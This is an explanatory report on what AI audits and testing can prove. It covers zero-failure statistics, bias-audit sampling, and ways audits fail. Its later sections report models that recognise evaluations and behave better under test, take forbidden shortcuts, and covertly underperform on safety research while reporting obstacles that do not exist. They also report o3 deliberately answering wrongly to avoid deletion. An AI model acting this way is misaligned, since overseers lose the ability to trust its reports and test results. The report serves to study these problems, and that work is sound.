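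AAL-4 looks much further away. It depends on hardware that can prove what it has computed, and Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible when they wrote. AVERI, the think tank whose launch Brundage announced alongside the proposal, has the more modest plan of running a few pilot audits to take the field from "0 to 1", as he wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*.

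## How much reliability can testing demonstrate?

Even an auditor with full access to a system can run only a limited number of tests, and that number limits what a clean result can prove. If an auditor tests the hiring tool on 300 applications and it reads every applicant's qualifications correctly, the auditor can be confident that it doesn't misread one application in ten, but it might well misread one in 200.

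### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the tool's true failure rate, the fraction of all applications that it would misread. If each test is an independent random draw with the same chance of failure, the chance that the tool reads all n applications correctly is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 0.5%, 300 tests would all come out clean 22% of the time, so a clean result wouldn't be surprising. With a failure rate of 2%, they would all come out clean only 0.2% of the time, so after a clean result the auditor can reasonably rule that rate out.

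By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The 95% describes the method, which sets the bound too low in at most 5% of cases. It isn't the probability that this particular tool's failure rate is within the bound, because that also depends on what the auditor knew before testing.

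A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day for a system used a million times a day. Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests without a failure.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean tests needed | Failures still possible at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 uses | About 300 | Up to 10,000 a day |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | Up to 1,000 a day |
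| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | Up to 100 a day |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | About 3 million | Up to 1 a day |
| Fewer than 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | Up to 1 every three years |

The same arithmetic gives the chance of finding a known kind of fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 10% chance of triggering it. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests will therefore usually miss a fault that would occur 100 times a day in a system with a million daily uses.

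Popular safety tests for language models are too small to reliably detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still get a perfect score 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 harmful requests, and 59% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520. Getting that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set in the paper's review had 2,100. The 1,000-answer sample in China's chatbot standard is also too small, since even a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

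An auditor can settle for less confidence or a weaker claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers AI systems that learn by trial and error, estimates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes about 45 runs without a failure. It also recommends adding tests in stages and stopping once early results show that the target cannot be met.

These figures assume that no test fails. With one failure, the auditor needs about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The developer may prefer to fix the fault and continue the count, but the earlier tests were of a different system, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. The same applies to updates, so a vendor that changes its tool every month would have to run the 30,000 tests every month unless it could show that the change didn't affect the results.

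Outside testers may not have time for large samples. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### Extremely rare failures

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common target for passenger aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. That target isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

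In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to demonstrate this kind of reliability. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would have to wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

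Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines an observer's prior beliefs with test results. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a probability of T/(T + t) of running another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. For the observer to give it a 50% chance of surviving the next billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

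Finding and fixing faults during testing makes software more reliable, but by less and less over time. In test data from a military-style command and control system, engineers needed almost 12 times as much total testing to make the expected time to the next failure 3.6 times as long. The most frequent faults show up first, and those that remain take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

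Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system handles one input a month and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, they could demonstrate the aviation target in 16 days. Few flight-control systems fit this description, but many AI tools come closer. A vendor could run 30,000 old applications through its hiring tool overnight.

Someone must then decide whether each output is correct. If an expert spends five minutes on each of the 30,000, the job takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The vendor could have another AI model mark the outputs, but if that model misses half of the failures, the bound doubles, and 300 apparently clean tests would show only that the failure rate is below 2%. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible.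 They argued that the main doubt is then whether the testing equipment and the method of judging the answers can be trusted. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that no software could ever be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that testers can collect about it.

Regulators have handled the gap in different ways. The certification guidelines for aircraft software left out numerical targets for software errors, because no available method could show that software met them, and described good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice doesn't show that software has reached the required level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical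 software, although the standard notes how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way.

Engineers can also design the system around the software so that safety doesn't depend on the software being extremely reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants, as the 1993 paper reported, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant therefore needs separate safety mechanisms. A frontier developer could similarly filter its model's answers and watch for suspicious accounts, rather than rely on the model to refuse every dangerous request.

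### Driving to a safety record

Self-driving cars show how much testing can be needed to demonstrate reliability, even when a company collects evidence on a very large scale. In the United States, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure formula to calculate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, the highest total they gave for comparison.

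Measuring the fatality rate would take far longer than setting an upper limit on it. If the cars killed people as often as human drivers do, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could test-drive its cars enough before release to establish their safety on fatalities.

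Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo (2026) reported in September that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. But those miles included a fatal crash. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. This death counts even if the Waymo car wasn't to blame, because the human death rate also includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. With one death, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles to support RAND's claim. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

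The evidence is much better for injuries, which are more common. Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's independent study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covered about 50 million Waymo miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. It also found that Waymo's rate for all crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little and the estimate was therefore less reliable.

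Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, so the public bore some of the risk. The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo notes that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for firm comparisons, and it uses separate safety reviews to decide whether each new version is ready. A frontier developer that replaces its model every few months has the same difficulty, although it can collect data from a million uses in a day.

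### Evidence from outside the tests

An auditor who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer tests. Suppose she thinks a program is equally likely to be free of a certain fault or to have it and fail once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 clean tests, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is fault-free at 95%. If she had started at 90%, the same tests would take her above 99%. But if the suspected fault occurs only once in 10,000 uses, 3,000 clean tests raise her 50% to just 57%. For very rare faults, nearly all of her final confidence comes from what she believed at the start. In a similar example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who can test a system for only 1,000 hours wants to be 50% confident that it will run for a million hours without failing. The observer must have essentially that much confidence before testing begins.

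One basis for the starting belief is the developer's record with similar products. If a method has produced n reliable systems out of n, and the observer knew nothing else beforehand, the estimated chance that the next one will be reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system will be unreliable. The formula assumes that the new system is the same kind of thing as the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between software products. It is hard to see how an auditor would measure it between two generations of AI model, since developers train the newer one to do things the older one couldn't.

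Testing a system's parts separately can take far fewer tests than testing the whole system. Suppose a developer's model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If they fail independently, a dangerous answer reaches the user once in a million dangerous requests. The developer could support each 1-in-1,000 figure with a few thousand tests, instead of running 3 million on the whole system.

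But the parts may well fail together. A request disguised as a scene from a novel might fool both the model and the filter. If the filter misses 20% of the answers the model shouldn't have given, a dangerous answer gets through once in 5,000 requests, 200 times as often as the developer calculated. Littlewood and Strigini described experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for another. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't establish independence by experiment when failure rates are very low, because that would take as much testing as they were trying to avoid.

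A similar calculation can make AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, seem safer than they are. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of ten steps in a cyberattack, and the steps are independent, it will complete the whole attack about once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that learns from its failed attempts, or finds a way to skip four of the steps, will do much better. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical certificates that put an upper bound on the chance of an agent completing such a task within a given number of attempts. These certificates hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, and changing those assumptions can substantially change the permitted number of attempts.

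A mathematical proof can remove the need to test some properties. The hiring-tool vendor might prove that its scoring program never reads the field in which applicants give their sex, which would establish this more firmly than any number of tests. However, the proof covers only what it states, so the tool might still infer an applicant's sex from a first name or a women's sports team. A proof also applies to a formal description of the software, which may not match the real product, the hardware it runs on or the way employers use it. Proving that a model won't help anyone to make a biological weapon would be harder still, because the developer would first have to define "help" precisely enough for a proof.

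Proofs can contain errors too. In a 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini complained that although the tools had improved, nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. An auditor could use such a record to judge how much a proof should raise her confidence.

### Small samples in a bias audit

Sampling error also affects audits of events that aren't rare. Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply through the hiring tool, and it shortlists 40 men and 15 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. This is below the four-fifths mark of 0.8, so the vendor seems to have broken its promise. But if the tool had shortlisted one more woman, the rate for women would have been 32% and the ratio exactly 0.8.

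The standard way to measure this uncertainty uses the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of the square root of (1/15 − 1/50 + 1/40 − 1/100), or about 0.248. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.774 to 0.199, which converts back to a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.46 to 1.22. These figures are therefore compatible with a tool that favours men by more than two to one or one that slightly favours women.

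The interval matters if the auditor wants to say how the tool tends to treat women or how it will treat next year's applicants, which is usually what an employer or regulator wants to know. It doesn't matter for deciding whether the tool met the four-fifths requirement on the applications it received in 2025, because the auditor has counted every case and there is no sampling error. The ratio was 0.75, so the tool failed.

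More data would narrow the interval only slowly. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, it would run from 0.64 to 0.87 and still include 0.8. The auditor would need about 8,500 applications, in the same proportions, before the whole interval fell below 0.8. A large employer might receive that many in a year, but a small one wouldn't. An auditor could combine the records of several employers if their applicants and jobs were similar enough for the combined figure to be meaningful.

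Smaller groups make the problem worse. If a tool's true shortlisting rate is 40% for every group, a group of 20 people will still fall below 32%, which is four-fifths of a 40% benchmark, about a quarter of the time by chance. With five such groups, the chance that at least one falls below 32% is about 76%. Yet a group of 20 whose true rate is only 30% will pass about 39% of the time. New York City's audits compare combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so small groups are likely. Auditors can leave out the smallest groups, but then the report doesn't show how the tool treats those people. Publishing the number of applicants and the interval next to each ratio would at least let readers see which ratios are imprecise.

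### When the tests are not a fair sample

All of these calculations treat the tests as independent random draws from the system's real use, but tests of AI systems rarely are. If all 30,000 test applications came from German engineering firms, the hiring tool's failure rate for nurses in Portugal might be 50 times as high, and adding more applications from those firms wouldn't reveal it. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model beyond the settings in which testers tried it.

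Test prompts also tend to resemble each other. Suppose a set of 300 prompts consists of 30 questions, each worded ten ways. If the model's success depends only on the question, the auditor has 30 tests, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The set is equivalent to somewhere between 30 and 300 independent tests, and the auditor can't tell where in that range it falls without comparing results across wordings.

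Running each prompt only once is a mistake. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request on one attempt may answer it on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that testing one or a few answers per prompt can give a false sense of security. A model that answers a request once in 1,000 attempts on average will probably pass a single test, but a user who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

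Developers don't always publish enough detail to determine this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results of zero or nearly zero reported by large developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Google's counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of between 5 and 30 attempts. None of these numbers can be used directly as n in the zero-failure formula. Some reports of "0%" didn't give the number of tests, and without a rule for rounding, 0% may not mean zero failures. The review took only the earliest suitable result from each developer, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

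Attackers undermine the idea of a failure rate. Suppose one strange phrase always gets past a model's safeguards but would turn up by chance in only one prompt in a billion. An auditor who tries 30,000 ordinary prompts will almost certainly miss it. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and once one of them finds the phrase, they can use it every time and post it online. The failure rate then depends on how many people have read the post. The statistical bound is a reasonable guide to accidents among ordinary users, but an auditor learns more about attacks by letting skilled people search for weaknesses. If they find nothing, no formula converts their effort into a failure rate.

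### Tests that measure something else

A large, random and independent set of tests is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. A model might refuse 3,000 crude requests for help with violence because it recognises certain words. This would support the claim that the model refuses crude requests, but the developer might report it as a "safety" score. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

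In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found at least one weakness in almost every one. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as was often the case for qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

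The zero-failure bound requires random draws, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions. Another 12% relied entirely on whatever data was easily available, and 27% did so in part. They give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. About 38% of the benchmarks reused questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which the model may have seen in training. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell whether a two-point difference between models was real.

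The review covers only academic benchmarks published up to 2024, and developers' internal tests may be better or worse. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, which suggests that validity is hard to judge. Still, an auditor who relies on a well-known benchmark shouldn't assume that someone else has checked it. She can ask for the definition of what it measures, read a sample of the questions, and see whether the score predicts anything outside the test.

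### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Auditors may be able to learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, estimated each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that it would produce a harmful answer, even when the model's actual answer was harmless. For some kinds of answer, researchers can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, without generating thousands of answers.

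Most of the risk comes from a few unusually effective queries. Jones and colleagues found that the most effective queries' probabilities of producing a harmful answer rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. Suppose that the most effective 1% of queries each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most effective 0.1% have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. With a tenfold increase in queries, the base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the best query in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. The developer would have this warning before any harmful answer had appeared in a test.

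They tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. For the single most effective query, across all the test sizes they tried, the forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean a true rate of 1 in 100, but a clean result on 900 queries gives only an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it.

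Newer work addresses the same problem by making the rare event more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, in which researchers adjust a model to produce harmful answers more often, then reduce the weight of each harmful answer according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of one severe behaviour, extreme use of computing resources, in 12 models, including two frontier models. It notes that OpenAI's method of simulating real use becomes less informative as the behaviour gets rarer.

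*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as in its infancy and predicts that behaviour nobody saw during development will become prominent once a model is widely used. The forecasts also keep some of the assumptions behind the zero-failure bound. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries came from the same source as real ones and that attackers didn't adapt to the model's defences. Their largest simulated deployment had 90,000 queries, which a service receiving a million a day would reach in just over two hours.

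## Can a system pass an audit and still be unsafe?

Yes, and more tests don't always help. An auditor can run thousands of tests correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently under test, the tests don't bring out its full ability, the company chooses which version or results to show, or the test environment isn't what the auditor thinks it is. All four problems have occurred with AI systems.

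### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 interrupted a test of whether it would flatter people about their political views, saying "I think you're testing me" (Fortune, 2025). Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to recognise a test. A model with this ability may behave better during an audit than it usually does, and auditors can't tell from its answers alone.

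Newer models are better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), written with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

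Models may recognise an evaluation without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

Developers therefore also look for signs inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's automated audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools found internal signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), OpenAI also reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.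 Percentages from different companies aren't comparable, because each company uses its own definition and tests.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

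The explanation seems to be what the models thought was being tested. When a model's reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the text, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning itself as a trick. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong aim moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test situations only approximately matched real ones, and the sample of six models was small.

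Other evidence suggests that models behave better when tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice tested a single task and calls the result very tentative. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made harmful actions more likely in some scenarios. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of such effects vary across models, and that adding or removing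 remarks about being tested has had little effect on some openly available models.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an audit could greatly understate how often it breaks rules. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 34% of real tasks but in only 7% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests and treats the rest like real tasks, the auditor would measure a rate of 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%, about a third of the true figure. To correct for this, the auditor would need to know how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes, and both are hard to measure.

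### Models that adapt to the person asking

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the tester. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this with Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a logged-in user's email address in the text that the model reads. The researchers made up accounts for 280 users in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. They gave the model each user's name, email address and occupation, and for each task asked it the same 100 or so questions for every user.

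The asker's identity was irrelevant to all of the tasks. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in moral dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard questions, grade another answer, and respond to requests that might be harmful. The differences were small on average. When the asker was a well-known AI figure, Claude's confidence in its predictions of its own behaviour fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving hard questions by 1.5 points, and its grades by 0.11 out of 10. It also reasoned more often before answering.

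Some individuals had much larger effects. The model's confidence in its predicted behaviour fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to be suspicious of such requests from Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought this treatment and thought it was almost certainly an accident of training.

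They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 of those. The effect was no weaker in newer models, but it was harder to see in their reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its traces and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, in 64%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, though Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would conclude that the latest GPT and Claude models had stopped paying attention to who was asking.

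The study measured mostly what models say about themselves, not how well they carry out important tasks, and the researchers deliberately favoured safety experts when choosing well-known names. Still, a model may behave slightly differently for an auditor who logs in with a work address at a famous safety organisation than it does for the public. Auditors can use ordinary accounts and repeat some tests under several identities. But models can sometimes identify an author from writing style alone, so a new email address may not hide who the auditor is.

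### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can respond to evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated an AI lab to see whether models working as coding assistants would sabotage safety research. The models couldn't reliably tell the simulation from real deployment, so their behaviour in it is better evidence of how they would act in deployment than their behaviour in an obvious test.

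But a setting that seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, according to Infobae's summary of *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), in which OpenAI describes the limits of its methods. A model can detect even a simulation built from real conversations if a simulated tool returns an inconsistent answer. An auditor would have to recheck a test's realism for every new model.

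With white-box access, researchers can try to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had created the behaviour, and an auditor of a commercial model wouldn't have that advantage.

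An auditor can also decline to give a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of an Anthropic model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. This was the right decision under the accounting rules, which don't allow a clean conclusion without enough evidence, but it left the public with no outside view of how the model would behave. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic says it will keep developing safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

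### Tests that miss what a model can do

A finding of "no dangerous capability" means that nobody got the model to show one. When the fictional auditor reran the developer's biology test with more effort, the score rose from 41% to 55%, and a user might find a way to raise it further. Such tests therefore establish only the minimum a model can do.

An audit can greatly underestimate what a system can do. In 2024, Meta published a set of cybersecurity tests on which the best language model scored 5% on one kind of software flaw and 24% on another. A few months later, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in software, reran the tests and gave the models the tools a human expert would use, more room to reason and several attempts. The top scores rose to 100% and 76%. An auditor who had relied on the first results would have concluded that the models of the time were nearly useless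 for this work.

Measurements of evaluation awareness have had the same problem. Earlier researchers picked five questions that worked well on one OpenAI model and used them on every model, which made some models look less able to spot a test than they were. Li and colleagues searched for the best questions for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts, and checked them on the rest. This raised some models' scores by up to 0.08, although it made little difference for GPT-5.4.

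Because refusals can also hide an ability, developers test a "helpful-only" version, which they haven't trained to refuse. In such a test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was still well below the level needed to run a propaganda campaign on its own. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1, however, scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models, and because it measured persuasion of simulated people instead of real ones.

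A harder problem is a model that underperforms without refusing. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi discusses a case that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's researchers noticed that during safety research, GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They gave it matched coding tasks, and it completed about 16% of the required items when the description made the task look like capabilities work, and about 10% when it looked like safety research. In most of the sessions that had prompted the concern, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

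An OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, said there was no evidence that the model was being strategic, and suggested that it found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. Whatever the motive, a capability test that happened to look like safety research would have understated this model's ability by more than a third. IAPS also describes a case in which OpenAI's earlier model o3 worked out the right answers to a test and then deliberately gave wrong ones to avoid deletion.

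Auditors can make deliberate failure harder to sustain by spending more time, using better tools and fine-tuning the model on similar problems. But Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Test results also cannot show that an auditor has tried hard enough.

A developer can allow for this by acting before a model reaches the danger level. If the fictional developer had set its threshold for extra safeguards at 35% instead of 50%, the first result of 41% would have triggered them. The size of the margin is a guess about how much better future users will be at drawing out the model's abilities. In the Project Zero case, a margin of 15 points would have been far too small.

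### Companies that choose the version, the test or the date

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case of a company shaping its own test results. The cars had software that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

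The official laboratories' measurements were correct, because the cars did meet the emissions limit in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled about 500,000 cars before it admitted cheating on the tests.

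The European Union responded by adding road tests from 2017, which were much harder to cheat. Traffic, weather and hills make road results less consistent than laboratory ones, so the first rules let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

A dishonest AI vendor could copy Volkswagen's method, for example by building a hiring tool that corrects its scores for bias only when a batch of applications looks like an auditor's sample. But a language model can also learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that as it trained o3 and later models to be more capable, their reasoning referred more often to how the task would be graded or overseen. Auditors of a language model can't look for the code that detects a test, as Volkswagen's investigators could, because there is no such code.

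AI companies have also presented selected results. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a website that ranks models by which answers people prefer. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released. When the site tested the released version, it came 32nd. Researchers led by a lab at the AI company Cohere then reported that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the site before the launch.

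Testing many variants and publishing only the best score raises that score even if no variant is better than the others. If the variants are equally good, and chance moves each measured score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the best of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points above the variants' true level. LMArena measures popularity rather than safety, but a developer could inflate a safety test score in the same way.

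Selective reporting can be milder than this. cheema complains that in the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic published how often the model's awareness of a test affected its choices, but little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, and it published more about evaluation awareness than it had to. But readers need the missing figures to judge how far to trust the rest of the assessment.

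The company often chooses the timing as well. If it gives auditors a model ten days before launch, they have little time to follow up a strange result, and the company has already announced or planned the release. It can also schedule an audit just before a change it knows will matter.

The main countermeasure is for the auditor to choose the version and the date, fix the tests in advance, and require a list of every test the company ran, including the ones it dropped. Outsiders have started to examine companies' internal tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, agreed in November 2026, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review the scope and quality of the company's own alignment evaluations. They may find weak or missing tests, but the pilot covers only tests of models after the main training, and OpenAI's participation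 was voluntary. Reviewers also can't examine unrecorded results. According to NPR, evaluators say no standards exist for what their reports must include or leave out.

### Test environments that reached real systems

In 2026 several companies discovered that tests of their models' hacking abilities had affected real organisations. Anthropic examined four such incidents, all in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. As is normal for these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released models.

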